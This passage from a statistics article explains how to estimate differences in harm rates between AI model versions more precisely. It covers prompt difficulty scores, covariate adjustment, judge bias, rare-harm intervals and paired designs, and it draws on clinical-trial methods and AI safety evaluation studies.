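A poor score makes the estimate less precise than a good score would, but the result is still valid. Under random assignment, the average score differs between the arms only by chance, so in a large experiment the correction averages out to zero whatever the score measures. Even a column of random numbers would be a valid score, but it would not improve precision.

Schuler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 500 patients for each of several situations, training the score on 10,000 past patients each time. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect:

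| Situation | What it would mean for prompts | No adjustment | Raw covariates | Raw covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data match the trial | Same kind of prompts, same judge | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Effect varies between patients | New version improves more on some prompts | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Past outcome differs from trial outcome | Earlier evaluations used another definition of harm | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
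| Past patients differ from trial patients | Score trained on another kind of prompt | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

Even a score trained on a different outcome removed a quarter of the error left after adjusting for the raw covariates. A score trained on a different population was almost useless, but it did not increase the error.

The usual standard error does not account for the fact that the score is estimated. Seya and Taguri (2026), in *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment*, prove that it is still valid for the treatment effect in large samples, although the same omission makes intervals too narrow in many other two-stage methods. The estimated effect converges to the same value whichever score the analyst uses, so small errors in the score hardly change it. The result also covers machine learning models, provided their predictions converge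 as the data grow, even if they converge to the wrong function. In simulations with 100 trial subjects and little historical data, however, the usual intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and intervals that allowed for the estimated score came closer to 95%.

### A stratified version for yes-or-no outcomes

The European Medicines Agency accepted PROCOVA for the primary analysis of mid- and late-stage drug trials in 2022, according to Vanderbeek, Vidovszky and colleagues (2023), in *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method*, but only for continuous outcomes. Linear adjustment is still valid for harm, which is a yes-or-no outcome, as the previous section explained. Vanderbeek, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Binary Outcomes Using Stratification*, offer a version made for such outcomes. The analyst divides the historical scores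 into, say, five equal groups and fixes the boundaries before the trial. Each new subject then falls into one of these strata, and the analyst combines the strata into a single risk ratio with the Mantel-Haenszel formula:

risk ratio = Σ(Z₁N₀/N) / Σ(Z₀N₁/N)

In each stratum, Z₁ and Z₀ are the numbers of harmful responses from the new and old versions, N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of prompts they answered, and N = N₁ + N₀. The sums run over the strata.

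The method assumes that the risk ratio is the same in every stratum. This is false in the running example, where the ratio is 0.25 for easy prompts and 0.40 for hard ones. The formula still gives 0.39, the ratio of the two overall harm rates, because random assignment splits every stratum between the versions in about the same proportion, so each stratum counts according to its size.

In simulated trials of 800 subjects, a score with an R² of about 0.2 reduced the variance by about 20%. When the score predicted less well in the trial than in the historical data, the reduction fell to about 9%. In the Alzheimer's trial, the reduction was 6% or 8%, depending on how much decline counted as progression of the disease. A team that plans its sample size from a score's past accuracy should leave some margin.

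### Where a score for prompts can come from

The most obvious source for a prompt's difficulty score is the harm rate of earlier model versions on the same prompt. Schuler and colleagues exclude patients who appear in both the historical data and the trial, but a prompt's own history can be used because it is measured before the assignment, like the pre-experiment data in CUPED. *CUPED on Steroids* (Pankratev and Arora, 2026) extends CUPED to use several past measurements instead of one, and a safety team could likewise use several past versions.

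The value of a prompt's history depends on how many past responses the team has and how consistent they are. If all of them come from the old version, a score based on k past responses per prompt achieves a fraction B/(B + W/k) of the possible gain, where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between responses to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the variance of the estimated difference the score removes. The second column is the running example. The third is the earlier variant, in which the old version's hard prompts split into prompts with harm rates of 10% and 90%. The new version lowers these rates to 2% and 38%, so each version's overall harm rate is the same as in the running example.

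| Past responses per prompt | Every hard prompt at 50% | Hard prompts at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 35% |
| 5 | 14% | 46% |
| 10 | 16% | 48% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 50% |

A single past response per prompt is a much better difficulty score than an easy/hard label if the old version almost always fails on some prompts and seldom fails on others, but a worse one if it fails on each hard prompt about half the time.

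Prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for related models, though far from always. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from three families. 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 did so from all seven. At least 61 prompts drew harmful responses from all three models in Google's Gemma family, and 43 of those drew none from the other four models. If the Gemma models' failures had been unrelated, their harm rates of 5% to 6% would have led all three to fail on the same prompt only about once. A developer's own earlier versions are therefore likely to give a better difficulty score than another company's models.

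A classifier that reads the prompt can score prompts that no earlier version has seen. It should be trained on past harm outcomes rather than labels of how malicious a prompt looks. Mishra and colleagues found that 53% of their prompts carried a malicious label, but only 8.5% drew harm from any of the seven models. They measured how well classifiers ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.04 and perfect ranking scores 1. Without extra training, five existing safety classifiers scored between 0.04 and 0.30 when given only the prompt. After training on the seven models' responses, four scored between 0.38 and 0.51, again given only the prompt, and the fifth stayed at 0.05. These classifiers were trained on responses as well as prompts, so one trained only on prompts might do better.

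Hazard categories, such as weapons or self-harm, are the easiest source of a difficulty score, and many suites already have them. They capture only differences between category averages, so a mild question about medication and a determined jailbreak on the same subject get the same score. A team with many categories can replace the category names with each category's past harm rate, which leaves one coefficient to estimate instead of one per category.

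The last source is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In one common form, the probability that model m responds safely to prompt i is

1 / (1 + exp[−aᵢ(sₘ − bᵢ)])

where sₘ is the model's general level of safety, bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty, and aᵢ, called the discrimination, is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates difficulty and discrimination from many models' responses to a broad safety suite, with the aim of shortening and auditing benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same theory. For a difficulty score, its attraction is that earlier versions need not have answered the same prompts. A raw harm rate makes a prompt look hard if only weak models have tried it, whereas the item response model allows for their weakness.

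### Keeping the new outcomes out of the score

The simplest safeguard is to compute and save every score before either version answers any prompt in the experiment. The score may use past responses, including the old version's, but not the responses being compared.

An analyst can easily break this rule by accident, for example by updating each prompt's harm rate with the latest results or by estimating item difficulties from all the responses in the database. The score then contains part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose the score in the running example is the average of one past response from the old version and the new response from the experiment. Prompts assigned to the new version look easier because that version did better on them, so the regression attributes part of its improvement to easier prompts. The estimated fall in the harm rate shrinks from 15.75 points to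 about 9.

The safeguard depends on where the score comes from. A classifier should be trained only on responses collected before the experiment. The difficulties in an item response model should be estimated from earlier models' responses and then held fixed. People who assign hazard categories should see the prompt but not the response. They can do this after the experiment, because Vanderbeek, Vidovszky and colleagues also allow covariates recorded after assignment if the treatment is known not to affect them.

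A team without past data can learn a score from the experiment itself by cross-fitting. It divides the prompts into, say, five groups and scores each group with a model trained on the other four, so no prompt's outcome affects its own score. Pankratev and Arora use cross-fitting because a flexible model can memorise its training data, and its accuracy on those data then exaggerates how much variance it will remove.

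### Why the response itself is off limits

The response predicts harm much better than the prompt does. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the best classifier's score rose from 0.05 to 0.89 when it was given the response, and about the first third of the response was nearly as informative as the whole. The earlier warning about response length also applies to refusal and the judge's confidence, even though all three look like attractive covariates, because they depend on the response, which the model version generates.

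Adjusting for refusals, for example, can hide a reduction in harm. Suppose that refusals are never harmful and that 80% of the other responses to hard prompts are harmful, whichever version wrote them. The old version refuses 37.5% of hard prompts, so its harm rate on them is 50%. The new version refuses 75%, so its harm rate is 20%. If the team adjusts for refusal, it compares the versions separately among refusals, where both have a harm rate of zero, and among other responses, where both have a harm rate of 80%. The adjusted effect on hard prompts is therefore zero, even though the new version's harm rate on them is 30 percentage points lower.

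Adjusting for whether a version refused the prompt can reverse the result. If the new version refuses all the blatant requests but still complies with disguised ones, the prompts it answers are mostly disguised, and its answers may look worse than the old version's. The judge's confidence that a response is harmful is an even worse covariate, because it is nearly the outcome itself. Both measures are allowed if they come from earlier responses, such as how often previous versions refused a prompt or the judge's confidence about their answers, because these are fixed before the assignment.

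Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tries to use covariates that the compared models produce. Huang trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each, and compared their average accuracy. The covariate was the validation loss, which measures error on images held out from training, a third of the way through training. Because this loss depends on the model, a pooled regression could remove part of the real difference between models, so Huang fitted the adjustment separately for each model. Huang used the covariate only to calculate the interval and left the raw difference in accuracy unchanged. Eight of the nine intervals became 2% to 9% narrower with 50 runs per model, but all nine became wider with 10 runs.

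The narrower intervals are too short unless the covariate's true average is known from elsewhere, because the raw difference still varies as much from one set of runs to the next as it did before. Huang acknowledges that a stronger guarantee would require knowing that average. Huang also split runs of the same model into two fake arms, where 5% of tests should give a false alarm. The false alarm rate was 5.2% on average but 7.1% for one model on which the covariate predicted accuracy well.

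A difficulty score avoids this problem. The team knows the score of every prompt in the suite, so it can correct both arms towards the same average difficulty. This correction makes the estimate more precise by changing its value.

Huang also found that searching hundreds of training statistics for the one most correlated with accuracy increased the variance in six of nine cases, even though useful statistics existed in every case. The same risk applies to difficulty scores, so a team should choose its score in advance.

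### When the new version changes which prompts are hard

Developers often train a new version on the failures of the old one, so prompts that were hard may become easy. The score then predicts the old version's responses well but the new version's badly. In the planning formula, σ₁ρ₁ shrinks and may become negative, which reduces the benefit of adjustment.

If the new version's harm rate stays at 10.25% but its failures no longer depend on the easy/hard label, the adjustment removes 10% of the variance instead of 20%. In an extreme case, the new version responds harmfully to 20% of the easy prompts and 0.5% of the hard ones. Adjustment then removes only about 4% of the variance, but the estimate is still correct. Harm rises by 18 points on easy prompts and falls by 49.5 on hard ones, which again averages to a fall of 15.75 points.

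Lin's interactions matter more here because the slope differs so much between the arms. Schuler and colleagues suggest that methods that learn from the trial data may do better than a historical score when effects vary a lot. For prompts, this would mean cross-fitting a separate predictive model for each version, which can reveal the new version's weak points if there are enough failures to learn from.

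### HERO and the evidence from AI evaluations

No published comparison of harm rates seems to have randomly assigned prompts to versions and adjusted for a difficulty score. The case for doing so rests on related studies and on the mathematics, which depends on random assignment and applies to prompts as well as patients.

The closest is Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the games company Roblox. HERO uses past evaluation rounds to improve the estimate of a model's failure rate when expert judgements are scarce and most labels come from less reliable annotators. Its first step estimates how often each annotator catches real failures and how often each correctly passes good outputs, using past cases that an expert also judged. It then finds the failure rate that best explains the new labels. The second step corrects for the mix of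 cases in the new round. In simplified form:

adjusted rate = estimated rate − γ × (covariate average in this round − covariate average in past rounds)

Here γ is how much the estimated rate changes per unit of the covariate. This resembles the adjustment for a difficulty score, except that HERO compares one round with the past rather than two randomised arms with each other.

Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on models that generate 3D objects. For one dataset, annotators had checked the outputs of an older and a newer version on the same 532 prompts for a particular defect. The second step lowered the standard deviation of the estimated defect rate from 7.0 to 6.4 percentage points. The other dataset covered policy violations in objects generated from 2,046 prompts, with one type of violation as the historical data and another as the current task. The covariates were word frequencies in the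 prompts. Across the two datasets, the second step cut the standard deviation by about 5% to 10%, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.10 to 0.19.

HERO needs stronger assumptions than a randomised comparison. Annotators must be as reliable in the new round as in the old ones, and their errors must be independent given the true answer. The covariate must also have the same distribution in both periods. Prompt features meet that last condition if the prompts come from the same source. In the defect study, however, the covariate was GPT-5's verdict on each generated object, which depends on the version. If a new version produced fewer defects, GPT-5 would flag fewer, and the correction would pull the estimate back towards the old rate. The second step still reduced the bias in this dataset, from 6.2 points to 4.8, but a team comparing versions would do better to use only prompt features.

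## How much narrower the interval becomes for common and rare harms

A difficulty score can remove only the noise that comes from differences between prompts. The amount of this noise depends on how consistently the same prompts produce harmful responses.

### The largest possible R²

The best score a prompt could have is its own harm probability, p. Let m be the average of p over the suite, which is the harm rate. A yes-or-no outcome with average m has a variance of m(1 − m), and the part of it that comes from differences between prompts is Var(p). A score equal to p explains all of that part, so the largest possible R² is

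R² = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

This is easier to interpret in terms of repeat failures. Suppose the team takes every prompt that has just drawn a harmful response, runs it again on the same version, and finds that a share q of them draw harm a second time. A prompt's chance of entering this group is proportional to p, so on average q is E[p²]/m. Since Var(p) = E[p²] − m², the formula becomes

R² = (q − m) / (1 − m)

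If prompts that drew harm once are no more likely than others to draw it again, q equals m and no score can help, while if they always draw it again, q is 1 and a perfect score would explain all the variation in outcomes. A team can estimate this limit from an old evaluation by rerunning only the prompts that drew harm. R² also cannot exceed the harm probability of the worst prompt in the suite. If no prompt has more than a 10% chance of drawing harm, even a perfect score narrows the interval by at most about 5%.

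Statisticians often use a beta distribution, with parameters a and b, to describe how a probability varies between items. Its mean is m = a/(a + b) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so the largest possible R² is 1/(a + b + 1). This maximum is near zero when a + b is large, because all prompts are then about equally likely to draw harm. It is near 1 when a + b is close to zero and almost every prompt either always draws harm or never does. The harm rate doesn't appear in the formula, so rarity alone does not rule out a large gain.

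In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that a beta distribution with a + b = 1 fits the accuracy of language models on individual benchmark questions well. That would make the limit one half at any average accuracy. If harm followed the same pattern at a harm rate of 1%, about 93% of prompts would have a harm probability below 0.1%, and about 0.7% would have one above 50%. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and harm may be distributed quite differently across prompts.

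### A common harm and a rare one

The next two examples assume that the two versions have almost the same harm probabilities, so a single R² applies to both arms.

In the first, half the prompts have a harm probability of 5% and half have one of 55%, so the overall harm rate is 30%. Each prompt is 25 percentage points from that average, so Var(p) is 0.25² = 0.0625, and m(1 − m) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. R² is therefore 0.0625/0.21, or about 30%. The interval becomes √0.70 ≈ 0.84 times as wide, or 16% narrower.

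In the second case, 90% of prompts have a harm probability of 0.1% and 10% have one of 9.1%, so the overall harm rate is 1%. Var(p) is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.00073 and m(1 − m) is 0.0099, so R² is about 7% and the interval narrows by only 4%.

R² is low in the second example even though hard prompts are 91 times as likely as easy ones to draw harm and account for 91% of all harmful responses. Even a hard prompt draws a harmless response ten times out of eleven. The score identifies which prompts are more likely to draw harm, but most of the noise comes from which of those prompts happen to do so on a given run.

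| Harm probabilities | Harm rate | Harmful again on a rerun (q) | Largest R² | 95% interval with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 5%, half at 55% | 30% | 51% | 30% | ±5.7 points, adjusted ±4.8 |
| 90% at 0.1%, 10% at 9.1% | 1% | 8% | 7% | ±1.23 points, adjusted ±1.19 |
| 99% at 0.1%, 1% at 90% | 1% | 81% | 81% | ±1.23 points, adjusted ±0.54 |

For a rare harm like the second one, the number of prompts matters far more than adjustment. An interval of ±1.2 points is too wide for a harm rate of 1%, because even a version that never responded harmfully would be hard to distinguish from the old one. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 6,100 prompts without adjustment and 5,600 with it.

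### Rare harm in a few identifiable prompts

The last row of the table is the exception. Harm is just as rare, but nearly all of it comes from 10 of the suite's 1,000 prompts, each of which leads to harm nine times out of ten. The noise then comes mostly from how many of those 10 prompts each version receives, and adjusting for a score that identifies them removes this noise. The interval narrows by 56%, which would otherwise take more than five times as many prompts.

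The gain shrinks quickly if the score is less accurate. If the score flags 20 prompts and only 10 of them are hard, R² falls from 81% to 40%. The gain also shrinks if the new version stops failing on the hard prompts. Adjustment then removes about 37% of the variance, which is still five times the gain in the second row.

Something like this happens in practice. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, varying the random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's wording is). One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, fully complied in 5.9% of responses. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that the 112 copyright requests had a compliance rate of 45.9%. These figures imply that nearly all the full compliance came from copyright requests, and that a label marking those requests would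 have an R² of about 42%. This is a rough estimate, because Larsen used two judges and does not state which one produced the category figures. If the other prompts had a compliance rate of 2%, the R² would be about 31%.

### Gains measured in clinical trials

A real score falls short of these limits, and clinical trials give some idea of what ordinary covariates achieve. *Leveraging Prognostic Baseline Variables to Gain Precision in Randomized Trials* (Rosenblum, 2017) simulated two planned trials by resampling patients from earlier studies. One was for a drug meant to stop mild cognitive impairment from progressing to Alzheimer's disease, with the change in a dementia rating over two years as the outcome. Adjusting for the initial rating, a genetic risk factor, other medication and brain measurements increased precision by 13%, so the trial would need 12% fewer patients (1 − 1/1.13).

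Rosenblum's other trial, of surgery for bleeding in the brain, had a yes-or-no outcome: whether the patient had at most moderate disability after 180 days. Adjusting for stroke severity and the volume and location of the clot raised precision by 38%, equivalent to needing 28% fewer patients. A yes-or-no outcome can therefore benefit more from adjustment than a continuous one when the covariates predict it well.

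In *Improving Precision and Power in Randomized Trials for COVID-19 Treatments*, Benkeser, Díaz and colleagues (2020) simulated trials of a hypothetical treatment using records of more than 500 hospital patients in New York and a US government description of 2,449 cases. The outcomes included yes-or-no events, ordered categories and times to an event. In trials with at least 200 patients, adjustment reduced the number of patients needed by 9% to 21%.

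| Simulated trial | Fewer patients needed | Equivalent narrowing of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's prevention (Rosenblum) | 12% | 6% |
| Surgery for brain haemorrhage (Rosenblum) | 28% | 15% |
| COVID-19 treatment (Benkeser and colleagues) | 9% to 21% | 5% to 11% |

HERO's gains of 5% to 10% on AI-generated objects are in the same range. A safety team with an ordinary difficulty score can probably expect a similar gain for a common harm, and a smaller gain for a rare harm unless the same prompts fail repeatedly.

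The widest survey of outcomes, *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014), measures power, the chance of detecting a real effect, instead of interval width. It simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 12 outcomes, six of them yes-or-no, from eight studies, using treatment effects that an unadjusted analysis would detect 80% of the time. Adjusting for one to four known predictors raised the median power to 92.6%, about the same gain as adding 48% more patients. Power for individual outcomes ranged from 80.6% to 99.4%, so some covariates barely helped. Adding three columns of random numbers as covariates never reduced power below 78.5%.

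Those power figures can't be converted into narrower intervals for the yes-or-no outcomes, because Kahan and colleagues analysed them with logistic regression and tested the odds ratio. Adjustment generally widens the odds ratio's interval even though it raises power. A later section on odds ratios explains why.

### How much results vary between items in AI evaluations

Running the same test repeatedly shows how much of the variance a perfect difficulty score could explain. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two different prompts. They found that the share of variance between problems, which equals the largest possible R², had a median of 74% and ranged from 59% to 95% across the 14 models with consistent settings. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80%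 of problems. A perfect difficulty score would roughly halve the interval for the median model.

That is far higher than in the running example, where the old version's share is 30%, and a safety suite's share could fall anywhere between the two. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and they point out that more random responses would increase the variation within each problem. They also note that their problems were mostly very easy or very hard for a given model. Larsen's refusal data are similarly consistent, with 68% of prompts getting the same label on all 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B. A team can estimate the share for its own suite. In the programming data, two or three runs on half the problems were enough to estimate the share for the other half to within about 10 percentage points on average.

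Other studies report a share of variance that looks like R² but is calculated on a different scale. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. After a model had answered correctly, they asked it again while a user asserted a wrong answer, and three AI judges decided by majority whether the model gave in. The data cover 13,548 responses to 388 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 45% of the variance in whether a model gave in during its reasoning, and 46% of the variance in whether it did so in its final answer.

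These percentages come from a logistic regression in which each question has its own intercept. We can picture the regression as giving each response a hidden score, while the judges see only whether that score is above zero. The score is the sum of the effects of the model being tested, the dataset and the type of pressure, an effect for the question, and random noise. In a logistic regression the noise always has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. Islam and colleagues estimated the variance between questions at 2.745, and 2.745/(2.745 + 3.29) is 45%.

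Nobody observes the hidden score, though, and a harm rate is an average of yes-or-no outcomes. Converting a score to a probability squeezes differences near 0 and 100%. A shift of one unit on the hidden scale moves a 50% probability to 73%, but it moves a 0.1% probability only to 0.27%. The R² that matters for the interval therefore depends on how common the outcome is. If question effects follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2.745 and nothing else differs, the same hidden share of 45% gives these values:

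| Average rate | Share on the hidden scale | Largest R² for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 10% | 45% | 22% |
| 1% | 45% | 7% |

A team that assumed an R² of 45% when the harm rate was 1% would expect its interval to narrow by 26%, but the interval would narrow by only 4%.

The share in the sycophancy study also leaves out some variation that a difficulty score could use, because Islam and colleagues fitted the differences between datasets separately. These differences were large. Under single-turn pressure, the models' reasoning gave in about 64% of the time on pathology questions and 16% on questions about stereotypes.

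### When the interval itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the unadjusted interval is correct. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution. With rare harms, 500 prompts per arm may be too few for this approximation, because its accuracy depends on the number of harmful responses.

Suppose the old version gives 4 harmful responses to 500 prompts and the new version gives none. The new version's standard error is then √(0 × 1/500) = 0, as if its harm rate were known to be exactly zero. The interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.02 percentage points to a fall of 1.58, which just excludes zero. Yet if the versions were equally safe, all four harmful responses would come from the same version about 12% of the time. A better interval, which the statistician Robert Newcombe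 proposed in 1998, runs from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 2.0.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the interval is less reliable when the true rate is near either end. For a single arm of 500 prompts with a true harm rate of 1%, it contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which never has zero width, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The bootstrap does not solve the problem, because resampling an arm with no harmful responses always gives a harm rate of zero.

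Adjustment can also introduce a problem called separation. If one group has no harmful responses, the log odds that best fit that group in a logistic regression are minus infinity, and the software stops at some large negative number with a meaningless standard error. In the running example, the new version is expected to give about 1.25 harmful responses to its 250 easy prompts. In about 29% of experiments it will give none, and a separate regression in the new version's arm would then break down.

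Separation distorts a standardised risk difference less than the odds ratio from the regression. The predicted harm probability for the group with no observed harms is practically zero, which matches the data, so the averages still make sense. Firth's penalised regression keeps the coefficients finite, but its penalty pulls the average prediction towards 50%, which matters when harm is rare.

Kahan and colleagues also warn that adjusting for too many covariates relative to the number of events can increase false alarms. An experiment with 1,000 prompts and a 1% harm rate has about 10 harmful responses, too few to estimate a coefficient for each of a dozen hazard categories. This is another reason to use a single difficulty score. With so few events, though, an unadjusted comparison with a suitable interval may be the better primary analysis, since adjustment would usually add little precision.

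Related prompts can cause trouble even in a large suite, depending on how the team assigns them. If it assigns each rewording of a request separately, most requests appear in both arms and their shared difficulty largely cancels out. That doesn't happen if all rewordings of a request go to the same version, or if a version answers each of its prompts several times. For groups of k responses, the variance of an arm's harm rate is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

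1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of variance that lies between groups. When Zhou and colleagues treated five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results, the interval for performance on similar problems was about half as wide as it should have been.

Adjustment is especially helpful here. Suppose the running example used 200 prompts instead of 1,000, with 100 assigned to each version and five responses to each prompt. The naive interval would still be ±4.7 points, but the correct one would be ±6.5. The easy/hard label explains all the differences between prompts in this example, so adjusting for it narrows the correct interval to ±4.5. With real prompts, the label would explain only part of the differences, and the standard error would still have to account for the grouping of responses by prompt. Even that may not be enough in small suites. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard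 errors corrected for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow there, whereas a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate ones.

### A narrower interval around a biased judge

Covariate adjustment corrects for which prompts each version received. It cannot correct the judge's marks, because it takes them as the outcome.

As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% when only the judge's instructions changed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 versions of the instructions, using one judge model and one fixed response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Some versions asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and others asked for an overall verdict, but these differences in method mattered less than ordinary rewording. Rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to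 20.1 points, though GPT-4.1's rate never moved by more than 2.1 points.

Changing the wording of the judge's instructions could even reverse a comparison. Under one set of instructions, the harm rates were 7.9% for GLM-5 and 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under another, they were 15.0% and 16.8% for the same responses. If these had been two versions of one model, the wording would have decided which looked safer. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which wording is right. The wording mattered most for copyright requests, where it changed the harm rate by up to 39.6 points, and made no difference for harassment. Copyright is also the category that would make such a good covariate in Larsen's data, so a label can predict the judge's marks very well in the category where those marks depend most on the wording.

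The judge from the first section catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones, so the measured fall is 13.4 points instead of 15.75. With 1,000 prompts, the unadjusted interval is ±4.9 points, which is wide enough to include the true value. With 10,000 prompts, it is ±1.6 points, or ±1.5 after adjustment. Both of these narrower intervals exclude the true value, and their precision makes the judge's error harder to notice.

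Judge errors also reduce the benefit of adjustment, because false alarms on harmless responses are noise that prompt difficulty doesn't predict. In the running example, adjustment removes 13% of the variance with this judge instead of 20%. The effect is much worse for rare harms. In the example with a 1% harm rate, the judge would flag 5.9% of responses, about 85% of those would be harmless, and the largest possible R² would fall from 7% to 1%.

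A judge that is merely inconsistent has a similar effect on R². When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had AI judges score the same items repeatedly, 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within a question. Averaging several verdicts on each response reduces this noise but does not remove a bias that all the verdicts share.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same distinction. Adding items and repeated runs reduces the noise from each, but the effect of the scoring method shrinks only if the team averages over several methods. If the team doesn't, Messing recommends reporting how much the result changes with the method. For a comparison of two versions, that means judging the same responses under several reasonable wordings of the judge's instructions and reporting the adjusted difference for each. Having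 experts check a random sample of responses from both arms would also show how often the judge is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for one version.

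## Running both versions on every prompt instead

Adjusting for a difficulty score removes only the noise that the score predicts, and someone has to build the score first. The paired design doesn't need one, because both versions answer every prompt and so neither can get an easier set.

### The variance of a paired comparison

For each prompt, the team subtracts the old version's outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) from the new version's. The difference is −1 if only the old version's response was harmful, +1 if only the new version's was, and 0 if the judge marked both the same. The average of these differences is the risk difference.

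Their variance follows from the law of total variance, where X is now the prompt itself instead of a covariate. The versions write their responses separately, so on any one prompt the variance of the difference is the sum of the two versions' variances. The expected difference on a prompt is the new version's effect on that prompt, which varies across the suite. With n prompts, the variance of the estimated risk difference is therefore

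[E Var(Y₁|X) + E Var(Y₀|X) + Var(effect given X)] / n

The first two terms are the noise between responses to the same prompt, and the third is the variation in the effect across prompts. The difficulty that both versions share cancels out. If the new version lowered every prompt's harm probability by 5 percentage points, the third term would be zero, however much the prompts differed in difficulty.

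In the running example the terms are 0.0825, 0.1348 and 0.0203, assuming that the easy/hard label captures all the difficulty. Their sum is 0.2376, so running both versions on 1,000 prompts gives an interval of ±3.0 points. Random assignment gave ±4.7 points without adjustment and ±4.2 with it, but needed 1,000 responses, while running both versions needs 2,000.

With real data, the team can calculate the standard error from four counts. On average, the running example gives these:

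| | New version harmful | New version harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 50 | 210 |
| Old version harmless | 52 | 688 |

The variance of the differences is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree, minus the square of the risk difference. That is 0.262 − 0.025, or about 0.237, which matches the formula apart from rounding. (The 262 disagreements also give an odds ratio, which the next section takes up.)

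In the earlier example where the harm rate falls only from 26% to 22%, the interval around the 4-point fall included zero. Running both versions on all 1,000 prompts narrows that interval to ±3.2 points, which is enough to exclude zero.

### What pairing gains in real evaluations

The advice to analyse paired differences in language model evaluations goes back to Miller, although machine translation researchers had used paired tests since at least 2004. Miller writes the variance in another form:

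[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(p₁, p₀)] / n

Here p₁ and p₀ are a prompt's harm probabilities under the new and old versions. The first two terms are what two separate sets of n prompts would give, so pairing helps as long as the versions tend to find the same prompts hard. If both versions' outcomes have the same variance, the share of the variance that pairing removes equals the correlation between their outcomes. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.)

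Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. By that rule, pairing would narrow the intervals by 16% to 45%.

The gain depends on analysing the results as pairs matched by prompt. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) gave 58 models the same test items and made all 1,653 possible comparisons between two models, using both a paired and an unpaired test. After correction for the number of tests, the paired test found differences in 54 comparisons and the unpaired test found none.

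Those results concern other kinds of score, but there is now similar evidence for harm rates. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,600 harmful requests to Qwen3 models of four sizes, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and then off. An AI judge marked one answer to each request in each mode. The paired intervals for the difference in harm rates ranged from ±1.7 to ±2.3 percentage points. The usual unpaired formula, applied to the same harm rates, gives ±2.6 to ±3.5, so pairing narrowed the intervals by 34% to 38%.

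With randomly assigned prompts and the same number of responses, a difficulty score would need an R² of about 60% to do as well. That is at least twice what biostatisticians expect of a good prognostic model. However, the two modes share the same weights, which probably makes their failures unusually similar. Latif and colleagues also compared two branches of the OLMo 3 model that were trained differently after a common start. For these branches, the equivalent R² was 33% on one set of prompts and 47% on another, still more than most scores achieve.

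For the largest Qwen3 model, reasoning raised the harm rate by 1.7 points, with a paired interval from 0.1 to 3.4. An unpaired interval would have run from about −1 to 4.4. Even the paired result is borderline, since an exact test gave a p-value of 0.0535.

### Comparing designs at the same cost

Running both versions on all 1,000 prompts takes 2,000 responses, twice as many as splitting the prompts between them. A fairer comparison gives both designs 1,000 responses, so the paired design covers only 500 prompts. The table also includes the earlier variant in which the old version's hard prompts have harm probabilities of either 10% or 90%, because the easy/hard label doesn't capture that difference.

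| Design | Prompts | Responses | Every hard prompt at 50% | Hard prompts at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, unadjusted | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4.7 | ±4.7 |
| Random, adjusted for the easy/hard label | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
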